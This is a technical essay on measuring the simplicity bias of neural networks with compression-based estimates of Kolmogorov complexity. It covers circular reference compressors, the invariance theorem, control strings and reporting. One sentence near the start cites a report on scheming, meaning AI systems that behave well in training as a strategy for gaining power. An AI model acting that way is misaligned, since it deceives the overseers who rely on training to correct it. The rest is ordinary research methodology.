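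Joe Carlsmith describes a more general form of this mistake in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power. He calls it "trivial simplicity" when "simpler" is just another word for "more probable beforehand". If 1,000 people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because more people fit it. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent standard are also more probable. −log2 P(f) is trivial simplicity expressed in bits, though Carlsmith does not discuss compressors.

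### Predictors that resemble the source

In practice, Q is rarely identical to P. The average codelength of the source's strings under Q is again the source's entropy plus the extra bits from using Q instead of P:

E_P[−log2 Q] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

A low average therefore means that the source concentrates its probability on relatively few strings and that Q also gives them high probability. Neither term depends on whether those strings have short programs.

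If Q gives 011 a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest equally among the other seven strings, the average code length is the source's entropy of 2.40 bits plus a divergence of 0.03 bits, or 2.43 bits. A uniform code takes three bits, so the strings appear to have structure. If Q instead gives 000 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/14, the average rises to 3.61 bits. The same source now appears to have less structure than coin tosses, only because Q matches it less closely.

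The scatter in the plot has the same ambiguity. A point's vertical distance from the line with slope −1 is log2 of P(f)/Q(f), so the points lie close to the line when the two distributions agree. If the points lie closer to the line with a neural predictor than with Lempel–Ziv complexity, the predictor may estimate Kolmogorov complexity better, or it may just be more like the network under study.

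A very tight plot of probability against complexity should make us suspicious. Alaskandarani and Dingle report that these plots are triangular in nearly all systems studied so far. The most probable outputs lie near an upper bound that falls as complexity increases, and many simple outputs lie far below it. The triangle appears under different complexity measures, and even in systems for which researchers tried every possible input, so neither Lempel–Ziv complexity nor small samples can explain it. When we measure a source with its own probabilities, every rare output counts as complex, so the simple but rare outputs disappear from the plot.

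### How much the reference shares with the network

The reference compressor closest to P is a large collection of untrained networks with the same architecture and the same distribution of random parameters, because its average prediction reproduces P. Nobody is likely to use such a collection by accident with a seven-input network, but the circularity is harder to notice when an approximation replaces counting. For larger networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimate the probability of a set of labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide random networks. They use it correctly, as an estimate of P. If we also used the negative logarithm of that estimate as the complexity, both axes would show the same quantity.

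Prequential coding with the same architecture looks more independent, because the network starts from scratch and has to learn the function from examples. For an ideal Bayesian learner, however, the result is exactly the same. Such a learner starts with the probabilities P, discards every function that disagrees with the outputs so far, and predicts the next output from the functions that remain, each weighted by P. With the three-bit source, its predictions for 011 are:

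first symbol 0: 10/14, or 0.49 bits

second symbol 1: 8/10, or 0.32 bits

third symbol 1: 7/8, or 0.19 bits

The product is 1/2, so the total codelength is one bit, the same as before. For 000, the predictions are 10/14, 2/10 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/14. The two codelengths match for any source and any function, because the product of the conditional probabilities is always P(f).

Ordinary training does not do this calculation, but Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that it reaches each function with roughly the probability a Bayesian learner would give it, and they find the same for the seven-input system. A retrained network of the same type should therefore give longer codes to functions that random networks of that type rarely produce. The match is not exact, partly because one trained network makes a single set of predictions instead of averaging over all the functions that fit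 the data. Its average codelength can only be longer than that of the average prediction.

An argument in Valle-Pérez and colleagues' own paper has a similar weakness. Because their networks could predict some functions that have the maximum Lempel–Ziv complexity but are not random, the researchers suggest that the networks' simplicity bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel–Ziv. However, they generated these functions by drawing random parameters for the same kind of network. A learner tends to do well on functions from a source that resembles its own initial bias, whether or not those functions have short programs. The networks did no better than guessing on truly random functions.

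A pretrained language model differs more from the network under study. Its parameters come from human text, it usually has a different architecture, and it is given only the output string, while the network receives the inputs. Agreement between the two is therefore some evidence of structure in the function. They could still share a blind spot. If the network almost never produces the parity function and the language model fails to detect the pattern in parity's output string, parity appears in the plot as a rare, complex function, close to where a simplicity bias would put it. A measure that detects the pattern would move parity to the left, among the simple but rare functions that contradict the trend.

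A complexity measure's blind spot is easier to notice if the network does not share it. Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that if a measure misses an important pattern in a common output, that output falls far above the bound. Such a point shows that the measure is flawed, but a missed pattern in a rare output gives no such warning.

A file compressor can also miss the same patterns as a network, but only by coincidence. Nobody designed or trained the Lempel–Ziv method, which dates from 1976, to match the outputs of random networks. Its correlation with P could have been zero, so finding a nonzero correlation is evidence.

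The coding theorem method, which *SuperARC* uses, is another reference without a neural network. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, apply it to the parameters of trained networks, rounded to a few bits and cut into blocks of up to 4 by 4 digits. The estimated complexity fell as the networks learned and rose when they overfitted. This avoids the circularity, but it measures the complexity of the parameters rather than that of the function. The two are different because swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, rearranges the parameters without changing the function.

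### Complexity defined without a predictor

The safest designs determine each object's complexity before any network scores it. Goldblum and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by counting the operations in the shortest formula for each sequence. This definition did not guarantee that GPT-3's probabilities would fall as the count rose. The complexity of Boolean functions can be measured in a similar way, by counting the operations in a logical expression.

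Other definitions use the shape of a function. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) follows a network's predictions along paths between data points, approximates them with polynomials, and treats functions that need higher degrees as more complex. The paper argues that description lengths are universal in principle but hard to compute for neural functions, and that they rarely give a usable training objective. Degree is easier to work with, but it can differ greatly from program length. For example, a very short program can compute the parity of seven bits. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, parity is the product of the bits, a polynomial of degree seven, which is the highest degree that any function of seven bits needs.

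A definition of complexity can be circular even if it involves no neural network. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures complexity by how large a function's highest-order derivative is relative to its other derivatives. The paper justifies this choice with findings that neural networks have difficulty learning higher-order derivatives, and concludes that functions in which these are large are inherently more complex. If we define "complex" as what is hard for networks to learn, we can't use that definition to discover that networks are biased toward simple functions. The formula can still be useful for comparing networks, but it needs a justification that doesn't depend on what they have difficulty learning.

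Mathematical proofs offer a different kind of independent link. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that can apply the same layer any number of times and that store each parameter with fixed precision. As K(f) grows, the smallest total size of the parameters needed to compute f, measured in suitable units, approaches

K(f) / log2 K(f)

Complicated functions therefore need larger parameters in total, and the usual penalty on large parameters favours functions with short programs. However, the theorem covers only the smallest network for each function, not how often random parameters produce that function. According to Musat's preliminary analysis, common ways of drawing random parameters are unlikely to give functions the probabilities they have under Solomonoff's prior. Showing that random networks are biased towards simple functions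 therefore still requires separate evidence.

### The invariance theorem on short strings

One might hope that the choice of reference doesn't matter much, because the invariance theorem limits how far two programming languages can disagree. For any two general-purpose languages A and B,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. The theorem puts no limit on how large c is, though.

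We can use this freedom to make any string simple. For any 128-bit string s, we can define a new language in which the program 0 prints s, and a program that begins with 1 runs the rest of its text in an ordinary language. In the new language, s has a complexity of one bit, and every other string is at most one bit more complex than before. An interpreter for the new language, written in the ordinary one, has to contain s, so if s is random, c is at least about 128 bits. The theorem still holds, but each of the 2^128 functions is the simplest one in some language. The three-bit source that favours 011 does the same with probabilities.

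Musat cites earlier work for the point that, on finite data, someone could choose the language to fit any notion of simplicity. Philosophers of science discuss a similar argument about theories. *On the role of simplicity in science* (2013) replies that people often apply the argument only to toy models of scientific theories. This reply does little to weaken the argument here, since a function with 128 outputs is itself a very small toy model.

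Carlsmith notes that discussions of complexity often ignore the constant in the invariance theorem, and says it isn't clear when the constant matters to a given argument. This is easier to judge for a pretrained language model. If we treat a model with 7 billion parameters as a programming language, its interpreter takes up to 112 billion bits, so the theorem allows the model to rank any two output strings differently from an ordinary language.

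### What survives the objection

A codelength that includes the full description of the predictor remains a valid upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, even if the predictor is the source itself. In the three-bit example, any description of the source has to specify that 011 is the favoured string, which cancels the apparent saving. A description of the shuffled network would have to include the shuffle, and that would make it far longer than any output string.

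An ordinary random network, by contrast, has a short description. A program only has to specify the architecture, generate every possible setting of the parameters, and evaluate the network on all inputs. Valle-Pérez and colleagues note that the length of this description grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. Functions that random networks frequently produce must therefore have fairly short programs, and we can establish this without a plot.

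Suppose the program takes one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. The resulting upper bound on complexity is then too loose to be useful for a 128-bit string. But a function of 20 binary inputs has about a million outputs, and if random networks produced it with a probability of 2^−1000, its complexity would be at most a little over 9,000 bits. The reverse argument fails because a function that random networks almost never produce may still have a very short program. Only an independent measure of complexity can identify such cases.

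Every compressor has a bias, including Lempel–Ziv. This limits what the standard experiment can show, but some references are still better than others. An error in the Lempel–Ziv estimate can add scatter or hide a relationship, whereas a reference that copies P guarantees one. Agreement between several unrelated measures helps, though Carlsmith cautions that they could agree for many reasons other than all tracking some objective simplicity.

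Finally, we may want to know what is simple for this particular kind of learner. Marty and colleagues wanted to predict which features their networks would use, and they define a simple model as one that a network learns from few examples. They state that the description length depends on the learner, which may already contain knowledge about the task. They were therefore right to use the same kind of network as their reference, and their predictions could still have failed. It would take a separate argument to show that the features their networks learned quickly have short programs.

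Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining can make a solution simpler for a network in this sense, although its Kolmogorov complexity doesn't change.

For some purposes, −log2 P is the right quantity even though it doesn't measure program length. Valle-Pérez and colleagues use it to limit a network's error on new data. Let P(U) be the probability that a randomly drawn network fits all m training examples. If the examples are independent draws and the learner chooses among the fitting functions in proportion to P, its expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

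−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

With 64 examples, δ = 0.05 and P(U) = 2^−20, the error is at most 29%. If all functions were equally probable, P(U) would be 2^−64 and the limit would be 56%, which is no better than guessing. This calculation uses only the probability of the correct training labels under the network. It would give the same limit for the shuffled source if that source gave those labels the same probability.

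## Checking an estimate before relying on it

Even an independent compressor can give misleading results if the text format is unfamiliar to the model or the comparison strings are badly chosen. Quick tests on strings we already understand catch many of these errors, so it is best to run the tests before scoring any network.

### Comparing trained networks with random functions

Suppose we want to know whether trained networks compute simpler functions than chance would produce. With seven binary inputs, we could proceed as follows:

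1. Choose several target functions, from very simple to random, and pick 64 of the 128 inputs for training.
2. Train about 20 networks on each target with different random seeds, and keep those that make no errors on the 64 training inputs.
3. Run each network on all 128 inputs in counting order. Write 1 if its output is above a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise.
4. For each target, generate 1,000 comparison strings with the correct labels on the 64 training inputs and fair coin tosses on the other 64.
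5. Fix the compressor, its version, the text format and the input order, and test them on the control strings below.
6. Score every string separately. Subtract each network's codelength from the median codelength of the comparison strings.
7. Report the median difference for each target and how much it varies between networks.

Uniformly random functions would be too weak a comparison in step 4, because fitting the labels of a simple target makes a function simpler. If the target always returns 0, a network that fits 64 training labels and guesses at random on the other 64 inputs outputs about 32 ones. A predictor that only counts symbols encodes these outputs in about 107 bits, which is about 21 fewer than the uniform code takes, even though the network hasn't generalised. With a random target, the training labels alone take about 64 bits, so no network that fits them can compute a function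 with a description much shorter than that.

We can also count the comparison strings with codelengths as short as the network's. If none of the 1,000 qualifies, a random completion would match the network with a probability of roughly 0.001 or less. Varying the seed shows only how much the result depends on the initial parameters, so we should repeat the whole procedure with several choices of the 64 training inputs.

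### Control strings

The table lists six control strings with their scores under two simple measures. The Lempel–Ziv column uses the formula from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, and the next column uses the transition-counting predictor from the section on prequential coding.

| Control string | Lempel–Ziv | Transition counts | Expected with a language model |
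|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (128 zeros) | 7 | 8.0 | Few bits, mostly at the start |
| Periodic (0101…) | 21 | 13.0 | Few bits, mostly at the start |
| Copy of the first input | 21 | 19.0 | Few bits, with a jump at symbol 65 |
| Parity | 91 | 122.8 | Depends on the model |
| Pseudorandom (binary digits of π) | 150.5 | 130.4 | About 128 bits or slightly more |
| Uniformly random | about 150 | about 132 | At least 128 bits on average |

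If the constant string takes dozens of bits to encode, the format may be unfamiliar to the model, the total may include bits lost because the model gave probability to illegal tokens, or the prompt may mention coin flips. If the constant string takes few bits but the periodic string takes as many as a random one, the predictor detects only how often each symbol occurs.

The function that copies its first input tests how a predictor handles a change. After 64 zeros, a language model might give 1 a probability of 0.001, so the first 1 takes 10 bits, which is reasonable for an unexpected change. But if the following ones also take several bits each, the model adapts slowly and will overestimate the complexity of other functions with long constant stretches.

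Parity's outputs, listed in counting order, form the Thue–Morse sequence, which *Self-Index based on LZ77* (2011) defines by a doubling rule. The rule starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of the sequence so far with the zeros and ones swapped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001. Seven doublings produce all 128 outputs. But no block occurs three times in a row, or even twice in a row followed by its own first symbol, so a compressor that looks for immediate repetition finds little. Lempel–Ziv does somewhat better because it can copy from further back. It cuts parity into 13 phrases and the digits of π into 21 or 22, depending on the reading direction.

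A parity score near 128 bits means that the estimator misses this kind of rule, so a high score for another function may not mean that it is complex. A very low score could come from the model having memorised the sequence. To check for this, we can score the parity of only five inputs, leaving out the third and fifth, because the program is about as short but the sequence is much less familiar.

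Some measures rate parity as more complex than a random function. One is average sensitivity, the fraction of single-input changes that change the output. It is 1 for parity, about 1/2 for a random function and 1/7 for a function that copies one of its seven inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) points out that the copying function has low sensitivity even though half its outputs are ones, which gives them the highest possible entropy.

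The digits of π should look random to any compressor that hasn't memorised them. A language model may have memorised them because they are easy to find online, so the output of a pseudorandom generator with a new seed is a safer control. A test on only 128 bits of π is not very informative about Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that computes π could be longer than that. Several thousand bits of π definitely have a shorter program, and the test shows that the estimator can't find it.

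We need to average the random control over at least 100 strings. If the average is clearly below 128 bits, the calculation has an error, such as a missing first token. An average of 180 bits would mean that the model makes confident predictions without good reason, and the resulting error could be larger than the differences we want to measure.

The Lempel–Ziv scores of random strings exceed 128 because the formula only approximates a codelength. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) corrects the scale with

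rescaled score = log2(M) × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where M is the number of possible outputs. For our functions, this gives values from 0 to 128. The ranking stays the same, but rescaled scores from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same lowest and highest scores.

### Changing the format and order

Writing the outputs with commas instead of spaces, or exchanging the two symbols, hardly changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity. If such a change reverses the estimated difference between the trained networks' strings and the comparison strings, the original result reflected the format. It is best to choose the format using only the control strings, because a choice based on the networks' strings could favour the result we hope for.

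The order of the inputs needs a similar test. Switching from counting order to Gray code lowers parity's Lempel–Ziv score from 91 to 21, but raises the score from 21 to 28 for a function that copies its last input. A general claim about simplicity should hold under both orders.

To see how much of a saving comes from the order of the outputs, we can shuffle each string 100 times and compare its codelength with the average for the shuffled versions. The number of ones limits how much shuffling can increase the codelength. Specifying one arrangement of 64 ones and 64 zeros takes about 124 bits, but with eight ones and 120 zeros it takes only about 40. A small increase for a string with eight ones therefore doesn't mean that its order is random.

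Bakhtiarifard and colleagues used a gradual version of this test. They took an ordered object made of eight different symbols and shuffled a growing fraction of its positions, which should steadily increase its estimated complexity. The test also revealed a problem with estimators that look up short blocks in a table. Once a large object contains nearly every possible block, further blocks change only the repeat counts, and the estimates for ordered and shuffled objects are nearly the same.

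We can also flip a single output. Specifying which of 128 outputs to flip takes seven bits, so the true complexity changes by at most about seven bits plus a constant. Erturk and colleagues measured the average change for strings of 200 bits, on a scale from 0 to 200:

| Measure | Uniformly random strings | Strings spread evenly across complexity levels |
|---|---|---|
| Context tree weighting | 0.18 | 4.1 |
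| Lempel–Ziv 1976 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Block decomposition | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| Lempel–Ziv 1978 | 3.0 | 35 |

On strings across the full range, one flipped output changes the score from the 1978 version of Lempel–Ziv by 35 on average. A single mistake by a trained network could therefore make a simple function look much more complex, which is a good reason to use the 1976 version for small functions. This problem is easy to miss if we test only random strings, because the 1978 version seems almost as stable as the 1976 version on them.

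### Comparing rankings from unrelated compressors

A useful set of compressors includes Lempel–Ziv, a general file compressor such as bzip2, a small table-based predictor such as context tree weighting, and a language model. The absolute code lengths they produce are not comparable, so we compare how they rank the strings. The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank, and is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares compressors this way because the absolute distances it calculates depend on the compressor.

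A high correlation can be misleading if the strings form two groups. Suppose both compressors score every trained network as simpler than every random function, but their rankings within each group are unrelated. With groups of equal size, the Spearman correlation is still 0.75. We should therefore also calculate the correlation within each group. Ties are also common, because the Lempel–Ziv score of a 128-bit string changes in steps of 3.5.

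File compressors need a different procedure because their fixed overhead can exceed the 16 bytes of a single string. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) compressed even shorter strings, of 10 to 15 bits, 100 at a time. It sorted the strings into ten levels of complexity under the coding theorem method and made 100 files for each level. Files of more complex strings were larger after compression. However, a compressor also exploits similarities between the strings in a file, so the compressed size does not measure the complexity of any one string.

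To get an upper bound instead of a ranking, we can use the length of the shortest code that any of the compressors finds, as *Lempel-Zip Complexity Reference* (2017) recommends. This length must include the decompressor and the bits that identify it. The Lempel–Ziv phrase formula can't give an upper bound because it isn't the length of an actual code.

### Published comparisons

Most published comparisons on short strings involve only classical estimators. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) reports that the coding theorem method correlates strongly with lossless compression on strings of several hundred to about 1,000 bits, where both methods work. For shorter strings, *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) found that file compressors gave many different strings the same value.

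Erturk and colleagues found that methods with similar designs can give different results. On 200-bit strings, Lempel–Ziv 1976 agreed more closely with context tree weighting, which averages many predictors, than with Lempel–Ziv 1978. The 1978 version and the block decomposition method each rated some strings as simple that the other rated as complex. The study didn't test a neural predictor, though its sampling method would also work with one.

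In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the probability density that several networks gave them and compared the rankings with JPEG file sizes. The Spearman correlations were 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.73 for iGPT, which both predict an image pixel by pixel, 0.76 for a diffusion model, and 0.58 for I-JEPA, which was not designed to estimate probabilities. JPEG discards some detail, so its file size is only a rough measure of the complexity of the exact image.

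The rankings also show why untrained networks make a useful comparison. Rankings from untrained iGPT and PixelCNN++ networks had almost no correlation with those from the trained versions (0.03 and 0.02), but for Glow, another image network, the correlation was 0.48. Lu and colleagues then trained each network on just one very complex image. The resulting rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.94 or more for iGPT and at least 0.84 for Glow, but at only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. The preference for simple images therefore doesn't require simple training images, although its strength depends on the architecture.

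Their results include two exceptions. The first is that DINOv2's ranking of CIFAR-10 images had almost no correlation with those of three of the other networks, perhaps because the researchers had to enlarge the small images to fit its input size. On larger images, it agreed with the other networks it was compared with. The second is that Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Adding a little random noise to the photographs reversed the order, although it barely changed their overall variance. This reversal is reasonable for a complexity measure, because noise in every pixel adds many unpredictable bits, but it means that two datasets are comparable only if they have similar amounts of noise.

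*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) ranked 19 image datasets using classical compressors, and the rankings agreed well. The ranking by PNG size had Spearman correlations of about 0.80–0.95 with those from zip, bzip2, zstd and NumPy's compressed format. Most of these are general-purpose compressors that look for repeated byte sequences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a compressor of a very different design.

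Which of two kinds of data looks simpler can depend on the compressor and on how much context it has. In Delétang and colleagues' tests, gzip compressed speech better than text when it processed both in short chunks, but when it processed whole files it compressed text better (to 32.3% of its original size, compared with 36.4% for speech). Chinchilla 70B compressed text far better than speech even in short chunks. The transformer with 3.2 million parameters compressed speech slightly worse than images, although gzip, Chinchilla and two smaller transformers with the same training all compressed speech much better than images.

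Estimators can disagree about the effect of training. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found with their own method that parameter complexity fell with training, but on the same networks, neither gzip nor the ordinary block decomposition method showed a meaningful relationship with learning. Anyone claiming that training simplifies parameters would therefore have to name the estimator.

Language models are also less reliable for comparing two strings by compressing them together than we might expect from their short codes. Hurwitz and colleagues warn that the results are unpredictable, probably because the joined text is unlike anything in the training data. *Lossless Compression via Chained Lightweight Neural Predictors with Information Inheritance* (2026) found that neural compressors generally produced shorter codes than gzip, 7z and zstd on long files, but this doesn't guarantee that they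 rank short strings more accurately.

### Choosing an estimator and reporting the result

Every result should come with the reference compressor's name and version, the input order, the exact text format (if any) and the results on the control strings. The table lists what else to report for each kind of question.

| Question | Estimator | Charge for model size? | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two functions is simpler? | Lempel–Ziv and at least one unrelated predictor | No, if the same model scores both | Both rankings, and the results in a second format and order |
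| Could the outputs be fair coin tosses? | Language model fixed beforehand | No | Number of strings tested, bits saved, variation between repeated runs |
| What is an upper bound on K? | Shortest valid code or program found | Yes | Size of the decompressor, bits for every choice made after seeing the string |
| Are trained networks simpler than chance? | Lempel–Ziv and a language model, with random completions as the comparison | No | Training inputs, seeds, spread across networks and training sets |
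| How easily does a network learn the function? | Prequential codelength | No trained parameters; add the training program for a bound on K | Architecture, block sizes, tuning, spread across seeds and shuffles |
| How much did a network learn from noisy labels? | Area above the final loss, or a requential code | No for the area; the requential code describes the network itself | Which loss was subtracted, its value, spread across seeds |
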